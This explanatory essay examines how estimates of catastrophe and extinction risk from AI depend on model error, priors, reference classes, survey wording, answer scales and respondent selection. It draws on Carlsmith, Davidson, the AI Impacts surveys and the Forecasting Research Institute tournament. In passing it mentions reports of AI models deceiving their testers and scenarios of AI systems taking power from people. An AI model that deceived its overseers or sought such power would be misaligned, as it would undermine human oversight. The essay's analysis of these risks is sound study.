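Suppose a model estimates a 1% risk, we think it's 80% likely to be sound, and we would put the risk at 10% if it isn't. The overall risk is then 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%, nearly three times the model's estimate.

Ord and colleagues studied much smaller probabilities. One safety study had put the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, more than a million times the estimated risk. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years, though their corrected estimate was lower than the original.

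The correction can also lower an estimate. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk and is 80% likely to be sound. If we would put the risk at 2% were the model unsound, the corrected estimate is 8.4%. Ord and colleagues expected the correction to matter little for moderate probabilities, because they had in mind arguments with perhaps a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Models of AI catastrophe deserve much less confidence, so the correction can matter even for estimates of 5% or 10%.

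Estimates near 0% and 100% are especially sensitive to the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Thorstad's six numbers multiply to 0.00002%. Someone who trusted his argument but gave it a 1% chance of being wrong, and accepted Carlsmith's 5% in that case, would get about 0.05%, 2,500 times higher. Someone who shared Yampolskiy's 99.99% but gave the reasoning behind it a 10% chance of being wrong, and thought the risk would then be 50%, would get 95%.

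A hidden mistake in one model matters less when other models support the same conclusion. If two models are each 20% likely to be flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models for this reason, and suggest averaging them as weather forecasters do, with more weight on models that predict better. But nobody can check a model's record of predicting AI catastrophes, and the existing models aren't independent, since Bates's race model borrows its steps from Carlsmith.

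The correction also requires an estimate of the risk if the model is wrong, which the model itself can't provide. In the example that gave 2.8%, this estimate was 10% and contributed 2 of the 2.8 percentage points. Changing it to 1% lowers the total to 1%, and changing it to 30% raises the total to 6.8%. The estimate has to come from broader considerations, such as how often new technologies cause disasters or how a more capable species tends to treat a less capable one.

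## How much depends on the starting probability?

Considerations this broad can also supply a prior. People who agree completely about the evidence can still reach very different answers if their priors differ, as with the two pipe districts. The table shows the probabilities that result from three priors after evidence of different strengths.

| Likelihood ratio | Prior of 0.1% | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% |
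|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

A prior ten times lower needs evidence about ten times stronger to reach the same probability.

Moderately strong evidence can move two people's estimates further apart in percentage points. People who start at 0.1% and 10% are about ten points apart. If both accept evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, the gap grows to 83 points. It doesn't shrink back to ten points until the ratio reaches about 9,000. For people who start at 1% and 10%, that takes a ratio of about 800.

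Evidence against catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of one tenth moves the same two people to 0.01% and 1.1%. Their estimates are now only about one percentage point apart, but one is still about a hundred times the other.

A single finding about AI will rarely be a hundred times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one, so a large ratio usually has to come from many smaller ones. Fourteen findings that each double the odds would together multiply them by more than 9,000, but only if the findings are independent. Several reports of AI models deceiving their testers may partly repeat the same evidence if the models learned the habit from similar training.

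### Where a prior could come from

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one, so that the frequency of an outcome in those cases can serve as a prior. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no suitable class exists for AI catastrophe. People who disagree still have to choose one, and the candidates lead to very different priors.

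**Past extinctions.** The survival record of our species gives the lowest prior. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how high the yearly risk of natural extinction could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. They assumed a constant yearly risk, which accumulates like the hazard rate in Gan's model. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting this long would be about one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%, so the real risk is probably lower than that too. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 0.1% over a century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, makes this figure ten times smaller.

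Humanity's survival record may understate the risk of extinction, because only a species that has survived can look back at its record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in four ways. It is usually small if the ability to do science could have appeared early by chance, because on a very dangerous planet most species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so quickly and would see a short record. The bias becomes severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, which they find implausible. Their bounds also fit the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other human species.

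The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, which weakens the argument for using this class for AI on the grounds that extinctions are rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude human-made risks and think these are probably larger. They give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their highest bound. The record also covers only extinction, so it gives no prior for permanent disempowerment.

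People have feared that nuclear weapons or particle colliders would end the world, and so far neither has. A forecaster can turn this record into a prior for AI with Laplace's rule of succession. If N feared technologies have caused no catastrophe, the chance that the next one does is 1/(N + 2). A list of 10 technologies gives 8%, and a list of 100 gives 1%, so the prior depends heavily on which fears the forecaster considers serious enough to include.

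The argument for using dangerous technologies as the reference class is that AI is a technology, and people have managed to regulate or repair many dangerous ones. One objection is that few of those technologies could make plans of their own. Survivorship bias is also worse for this class, because nobody would be left to record a technology that had caused human extinction. And technologies that haven't caused a catastrophe yet, such as nuclear weapons, still could, so they can't be counted as safe.

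The reference class of more capable species displacing others suggests a much higher prior, perhaps tens of percent, if people build agents far more capable than themselves. Carlsmith describes the usual argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent, and so should be careful about building something more intelligent still. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage also probably drove some other human species to extinction.

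Carlsmith calls the argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process that produces AI systems. Also, many species have been displaced but only one came to dominate the planet, so all those displacements may amount to a single piece of evidence about what intelligence does.

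Carlsmith also has a "background sense" that visions of the future like the one in his report are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He offers no data for this, and he thinks some specific forecasts are sound, such as that the climate will be hotter. Treating his story as one of many detailed predictions of the future gives it a low prior. This gives much less reason to doubt that things could go badly by some route, and a detailed story in which everything goes well should face the same doubt. Carlsmith says he tried, hazily, to include such considerations in his numbers, so a reader who cuts his 5% on the same grounds may be counting them twice.

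Choosing a reference class also settles which facts remain to be counted as evidence, so double counting is a risk with every class. A person who starts from natural extinctions, at 0.1%, hasn't yet considered that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people. If that fact has a likelihood ratio of about 110, it raises their estimate to 10%. A person who starts at 10% because of what humans did to other species has already used that fact, and applying the same ratio again would raise their estimate above 90%.

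### A prior for when AGI arrives

Catastrophe estimates also depend on priors for their inputs. Davidson (2021) studies one of these in detail, the prior for when people will develop AGI, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which Open Philanthropy published a month before Carlsmith's report. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and who learns each year only how much effort and computing power went into AI and that AGI doesn't exist yet. He then asks how likely this person should have thought it, in 2021, that AGI would be developed by 2036.

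After 64 years without success, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance over the next 16 years.

Davidson rejects this because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. In 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. The result also depends on the length of the periods used, since the ten-year figure falls to 83% with two-year periods and rises to 99% with months. So he treats Laplace's rule as one member of a family with four inputs.

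1. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 50%.
2. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance. Laplace's rule behaves as if someone had already seen one success and one failure, so its value is 1.
3. The start date determines how many failures there have been.
4. The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, a given percentage increase in total research effort, or a given increase in computing power.

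If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

With N = 100 and v = 1, fifty failures lower the chance from 1/100 to 1/150. With v = 0.1 they lower it to 1/600, which Davidson thinks is too large a drop. With v = 10 they lower it only to 1/105, which he thinks is too small a drop. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

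The next table gives his results for the chance of AGI by 2036, with calendar years as trials and one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1945 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 11% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The first-trial probability matters most. With a 1956 start, lowering it from 1/100 to 1/1,000 cuts the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 about sixfold. A low first-trial probability also makes the start date matter less, because someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. For example, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence against getting it soon, and that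 anyone who puts the chance by 2036 below about 5% must mostly be relying on a low prior.

To choose the first-trial probability, he uses reference classes again. Scientific fields often achieve their central aims eventually, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. That record suggests about 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggests a figure below 1/130. Well-known mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, but he doubts that solving one is much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

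The central estimate is 4% when trials are defined by calendar years, 8% by research effort and 15% by computing power. Davidson expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. The estimate reaches 28% with a high first-trial probability, a start in 2000 and trials based on computing power.

He also varied the model's structure by requiring several steps in sequence to reach AGI in some versions. This made success in the early decades much less likely, but after a few decades the yearly chance was within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because neither version assumes anything about how many steps remain.

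His overall estimate mixes several versions, giving more weight to those under which the lack of AGI so far was more likely, and starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. It gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% and 18% by 2036, and 5% and 35% by 2100. He set the weights by intuition.

In a chain like Carlsmith's, a sevenfold range in this input would produce a sevenfold range in the total. If Davidson's figures for 2100 replaced Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility, Carlsmith's total would be 0.4%, 1.6% or 2.8%. This is only an illustration, since the two estimates use different dates and Davidson's AGI is a more demanding threshold than Carlsmith's.

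### How the forecast has aged

Nobody can score the 8% forecast for AGI before 2036, and even then the result may not be very informative. If AGI arrives by then, the outcome will favour Davidson's high-end inputs over his low-end ones by 18 to 1, but if it doesn't, the outcome will favour the low-end inputs by only about 1.2 to 1.

The years since 2021 have exposed a weakness that Davidson himself pointed out. The model counts only whether AGI exists, so each year without it is another failure, however much AI improved. With his best guess for the first-trial probability and each calendar year as a trial, the model gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 as of the end of 2020. If no system had met his definition by the end of 2025, the same formula gives 2.9%, even though AI systems became far more capable over those five years.

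In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out this kind of evidence made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. The omission now probably makes them too low. He meant people to update the prior with other evidence, so this doesn't refute it, but the 8% is a poor forecast by itself. Someone who accepts 8% as a prior and now gives AGI by 2036 a 50% chance must believe that the evidence he left out has a likelihood ratio of about 11.5.

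A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's illustrated 2022 explanation of the framework, objected that AGI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson answers a related worry by saying that his results come from the inputs he chose, not from taking the trials literally. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but the commenter's doubt is about the first-trial probability, which is the input that matters most.

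Another commenter, under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argued for earlier dates on different grounds. If the number of people interested in AI timing keeps growing exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them will live during the last doubling, so a randomly chosen person who asks the question should expect AGI fairly soon. The reference class is now people asking about AI timing rather than technologies, and which people to include is no more obvious than which technologies to include.

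### A model with a separate prior

A model of a different question shows one way to test sensitivity to a prior. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a system is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. The model gives every system the same prior of one in six, then updates it using 206 indicators, such as whether the system has an internal model of itself. It does this separately for 13 views of what consciousness is and averages the results, giving more weight to the views that experts found more plausible.

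| System | Probability after the evidence | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 28 |
| Chickens | 49% | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.6% | 0.05 |

Shiller and colleagues reran the model with average priors from 10% to 90%. The final probabilities changed a great deal, but the order of the four systems stayed the same. For each system, the evidence also moved the probability in the same direction whatever the prior, with one exception. On one view of consciousness, it raised the probability for language models when the prior was a loosely held 50% and lowered it when the 50% was firmly held.

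By simple arithmetic, a likelihood ratio of 0.43 takes a prior of 10% to about 5%, a prior of 50% to 30% and a prior of 90% to about 80%. The full model can give somewhat different figures because it also represents how firmly someone holds the prior. Three people who started from these priors would agree that the evidence counts against consciousness in these systems, but the one who started at 90% would still think it very likely. For this reason Shiller and colleagues decline to endorse the 8% figure and are more confident, though still tentative, about the comparisons.

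The models of AI catastrophe by Carlsmith, Bates and Gan don't allow the same test, because none of them separates the prior from the evidence. Carlsmith gets his range of 1% to 40% by changing probabilities that already combine the two. The interactive version of his model comes closer by letting users average in a separate estimate, but that average doesn't show how far the evidence should move someone who starts from a different prior.

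Carlsmith's 5% could come from a prior of 0.1% and evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 53, a prior of 1% and a ratio of about 5, or a prior of 10% and a ratio of about a half. A reader who starts at 1% and trusts Carlsmith's judgement of the evidence therefore can't tell from the 5% alone what to conclude. They should move to about 35% if his ratio was 53, and to about 0.5% if it was a half.

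## How much depends on how the question is asked?

Most published estimates come from asking a group of people for a probability, not from a model. The results depend on the wording of the question, the answer scale and who replies.

The best-known surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The researchers invited people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, about 15% of those contacted.

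### Three wordings of one question

In 2023 each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The shares in the last column come from the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| What causes the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
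| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second wording covers fewer cases than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause a catastrophe. Its probability therefore can't be higher, but respondents' median and mean estimates for it were both higher. If the wording made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in the means this large less than once in a hundred surveys. The much smaller 2022 round had a similar gap, with means of 20.5% for the second wording and 15.7% for the first.

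No individual respondent gave inconsistent answers, since each saw only one wording. One explanation, from support theory, is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture. Some respondents may also have read the second question as asking how likely extinction is *if* people can't control AI, which would justify a higher answer.

The 100-year limit made less difference. It lowered the answer, as it should, by 1.8 points, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the gap implies that the researchers expect nearly 90% of the risk to fall within the next century.

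Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist at some point, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with about 16.6% for the three extinction wordings pooled, even though assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, raise the risk.

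Grace and colleagues call the answers to these questions mostly consistent, and the medians are consistent, at 5% or 10% for every question. The means differ, which may be because of the layout. The fourth question also lists four other outcomes, which according to support theory should lower the answer for "extremely bad". A respondent could also give different answers and still be consistent if they thought, as Aschenbrenner partly did, that people might lose power to AI systems and end up in a fairly good world.

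Wording affects forecasts of timing much more. The 2023 respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but did not reach 50% until 2116 for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The form of the answer mattered too. People asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by fixed years put it 34 years away.

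An estimate of Carlsmith's feasibility step based on this survey depends on which question is used. The chance by 2070 is above 50% if the question is about tasks and below 50% if it's about occupations. Both questions also set a higher threshold than Carlsmith does.

### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers to the general wording (the table's first row) ranged from 0% to 70%. With a spread this wide, the median and the mean give very different impressions of the same answers.

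Ten invented answers follow much the same pattern as the real ones: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%. The two highest answers make up about three-quarters of the total. If the most worried person moves from 70% to 100%, the mean rises to 19.3% and the median stays at 5%. If the two people at 5% move to 10% instead, the median doubles, while the mean rises only to 17.3%.

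The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but the mean is better for someone who has to bet on the outcome and regards every researcher as equally likely to be right, for the same reason as in the game with the two coins. Choosing between the median and the mean changes the headline number threefold, more than changing among the three wordings changes the mean.

The geometric mean of odds, which Bates preferred, is zero if any answer is 0%. Some researchers answered 0%, so an analyst has to replace those answers with a small number. In the invented set, replacing them with 0.1% gives an average of 4.3%, and replacing them with one in a million gives 1.1%. The right replacement depends on what the researchers meant by 0%, which the survey didn't record.

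Medians also jump because people like round numbers. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% for the general wording and 10% for the loss-of-control wording, though the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was only four percentage points higher for the second wording (51%, against 47%).

### The round from December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The median answer to the generally worded question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

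The median had doubled from the year before, but that overstates how much the answers changed. Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, up from about 47% in 2023. The pooled mean rose by less than two points, to 18.2%. A small number of people moving from just under 10% to 10% or a little more would produce this pattern. The sample also changed, since fewer of the people contacted replied.

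Respondents still disagreed widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, with answers going up to 100%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That overstates the disagreement a little, since half of the answers lie between 1% and 25%, but policymakers who wanted a single figure from AI researchers would have to choose it themselves.

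Estimates of risk have been much steadier than estimates of timing. Between 2022 and 2023, the estimated date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, while the mean answer to the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. By December 2024 the date had moved another five years closer, to 2042. Apparently, either most researchers don't think a catastrophe becomes much likelier if the technology comes sooner, or they don't revisit one answer when they change the other.

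Also, the respondents gave these answers more than 18 months before publication, and before most of the advances and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments on long-range risks, found a much larger effect when it changed the scale. Alongside its 2022 tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to an account it wrote with Bridget Williams. The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI.

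The institute then went back to people from the same sample, gave them examples of events with very low probabilities, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage. The median for extinction from all causes fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues describe the two sets of answers as nearly six orders of magnitude apart, a factor of almost a million.

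In the pipe example, it would take about six independent hisses to change the odds this much, but the graduates had learned nothing about AI or pandemics in the meantime.

A likely explanation is that most people don't have a number in mind for such an event. They have a feeling, perhaps "very unlikely but not impossible", and turn it into whatever number is easy to write on the scale they are given. People mostly see percentages between 1% and 99%, so 1% or 2% already looks like a very small answer, and 0.0001% looks like false precision. On a "1 in X" scale, 1 in a million is as easy to write as 1 in a hundred.

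The examples probably matter as well. If the form mentions a rare accident that kills one person in 300,000, anyone who thinks human extinction is less likely than that has to give longer odds, even if they would have written 1% before seeing the example. The institute changed the scale and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

The low answer isn't obviously more accurate. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 implies about one extinction every 1.2 billion years, roughly a quarter of the age of the Earth. That is hard to believe of a species whose close relatives have all died out, even without considering nuclear weapons or AI. The 5% may be too high because small percentages are awkward to write, and the 1 in 15 million may be too low because the examples led people to give lower answers.

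The effect may be weaker among experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but guessed that it was weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views on the topic and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues make a similar case for AI researchers, and add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. These arguments are reasonable but untested. The three wordings in the 2023 survey varied the event and the deadline, but every respondent answered with a probability, so the survey didn't compare answer formats.

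The effect would depend on how the answers are summarized. Suppose every researcher who gave 1% or less in December 2024 really meant something close to zero. They made up about a quarter of the sample, so the mean of roughly 18% would fall by at most a quarter of a percentage point, but an average of log-odds could fall a great deal. The median would move only if people who wrote 10% also changed their answers, which is possible, since the graduates' median fell sharply from 5%. Estimates below 1%, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, are the most exposed, because even a tenfold fall is less than one percentage point.

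A direct test would be cheap. AI Impacts already assigns wordings at random, and it could assign half of its respondents to each scale.

### Who answers

Who is asked can matter as much as how the question is worded. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) gave the audience of about 180 the same survey before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people.

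They used the general AI Impacts wording but asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, and they replaced the free numerical answer with seven bins. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% bin and the mean was about 50%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16% among the 2023 researchers.

The added assumption explains at most part of the gap. Someone who puts the overall risk at 16% and sees an even chance that nobody restrains the companies can't consistently put the risk in the unrestrained case above 32%, even if all of the risk lies there. To reach 50%, this person would have to believe that unrestrained development has less than a one in three chance of happening, even if they saw no risk otherwise.

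The bins may also have raised the answers. Only two of the seven cover probabilities below 20%, so a person who picks the middle bin as a moderate answer will choose 40–60%. At least 53% of the researchers who saw the general wording in 2023 gave a probability below 10%. With these bins, they would have had to choose one of the lowest two.

Much of the rest is probably due to the audience. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title aren't a random sample. Kestin and Soares point this out, and also mention the two years of AI progress between the surveys. How much people had read about AI risk made no significant difference to their answers before the event. Even the newcomers who chose to attend seem to have been inclined towards high estimates, unless the bins and the added assumption raised everyone's answers.

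The talk, moderated conversation and audience questions, which together took about an hour, raised the mean by about six points, to 56.9%. The median moved up a whole bin, to 60–80%, which again makes the change look bigger than it was. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and the rest didn't change their answer. Most of the movement came from people who knew less about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine moved up. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the poll was anonymous.

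Selection could also affect the AI Impacts surveys, because most people invited don't reply. If the 85% who didn't reply in 2023 would have given answers half as high on average, the mean for everyone invited would have been about 9% instead of 16%. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent selection bias by paying participants and revealing little about the content in advance, and they found that most groups replied at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so it's unlikely that people already deeply worried about AI made up most of the sample.

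The bias could also go the other way. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. But it is hard to judge whether these researchers are more worried from the ones who speak publicly. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more, close to the 9% Nanda reached with Carlsmith's steps. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented.

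### Asking language models

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question in its original wording. He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and asked for a probability, a 90% interval around it, a main cause and a short explanation. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers to the same question was five times that of the models' answers.

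The models' close agreement is less impressive than the same agreement would be among 241 people who had each studied the evidence separately, because developers train the models on overlapping collections of text. These collections are likely to include the AI Impacts results, news stories about them and many of the individual estimates quoted alongside them. The 10% median for the loss-of-control wording had been public for more than two years when half of these models came out. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the true influence may be larger because he didn't analyse the models' longer reasoning.

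Training also helps to explain why the range is so narrow. A model trained on estimates from 0% to 100% tends to produce a typical answer rather than repeat one person's view, and developers then train it further in ways that may discourage extreme answers. Most of the disagreement among the original estimates is lost, and the 241 answers are probably not independent because the models learned from similar material. Kauk also averaged five runs for each model, which removes some of the variation between runs.

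The models' prompt, unlike the researchers', listed four possible causes of catastrophe with examples of each. Support theory predicts that such a list would raise the answers, so the models' 10% and the researchers' 5% aren't strictly comparable, even though the question itself was identical.

Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as models repeating the polls. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but raised the upper end of the interval. Perhaps the more capable models draw on some knowledge of what systems like them can do. They may equally have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Price is also only a rough measure of capability. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, which counts somewhat against the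 first explanation, since they are much more capable.

Kauk proposes checking whether models give the same answers when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Without such a check, someone who has already taken the surveys into account should assign the models' agreement a likelihood ratio close to 1.

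## What did the forecasting tournament find, and how firm are its numbers?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute offered people money to spend months on questions about extinction, which a survey respondent might answer in a minute. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters, whose records come mostly from questions about politics and economics, and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, and the rest on biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate.

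The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Each team wrote up the cases for high and low estimates, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

A forecast for 2100 can't be checked against the outcome when a tournament ends, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and those whose guesses came closest scored highest. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that extends to forecasts for 2100.

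### The medians

Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, gives these medians for disasters caused by AI.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

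The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each took decades. If AI systems took power permanently but left most people alive, that would count as neither, so the experts' 3% is not comparable with the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey, whose question included permanent disempowerment.

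AI experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate of catastrophe is nearly six times as high. On a log scale, the difference on catastrophe accounts for 84% of the gap on extinction. The rest comes from the implied chance that a catastrophe becomes an extinction, which is roughly 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. Some teams argued that AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that it might need to succeed only once, and could use engineered diseases or nanotechnology, among other means.

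At the time, the public forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that an AI failure would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 4%, between the two groups' estimates.

### Whose forecasts count

The next table shows how the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 change depending on who is included. The middle row covers people who answered a survey after the tournament, and the last row covers the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score.

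| Forecasters included | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 0.38% (88 people) | 3% (29) | 8 |
| Those who also answered the later survey | 0.225% (78) | 2% (21) | 9 |
| Top fifth by reciprocal score | 0.088% (16) | 0.24% (5) | 3 |

Leaving out ten superforecasters lowers the superforecasters' median by about 40%. The ratio between their median and the AI experts' median hardly changes, because the experts' median falls too.

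About 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out of the tournament. The 3% includes forecasts from 29 of the 32 AI experts, so if AI experts left at the same rate as other experts, many of those forecasts came from people who missed part of the debate. The 2% may better reflect what the experts who stayed believed, but it is based on only 21 people.

The institute recruited partly through blogs and Twitter, and it doesn't claim that its experts represent their fields. About 42% of all the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, who take AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised the experts' median. One forum commenter also suspected that experts willing to spend months on a forecasting tournament are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, whereas taking part in one is normal for superforecasters.

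The last row is the hardest to interpret. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. If people with this skill are also more accurate on long-range questions, the low numbers deserve more weight. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may just know their colleagues well. The expert cell has five people, so one changed answer could move its median a long way.

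### One set of answers, three averages

Hadshar and the institute report medians. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, a reanalysis of the tournament's data, reports averages instead. It pools superforecasters and experts and converts each person's forecast for AI extinction into a constant yearly risk. Compounded over the 78 years to 2100, its averages are as follows.

| Average | Yearly risk | Risk by 2100 |
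|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.4% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.12% | about 9% |

Averaging the forecasts for the whole period instead of the yearly risks would make the last figure somewhat smaller. But the choice of average still changes the pooled estimate about twentyfold, compared with the eightfold difference between the two groups' medians.

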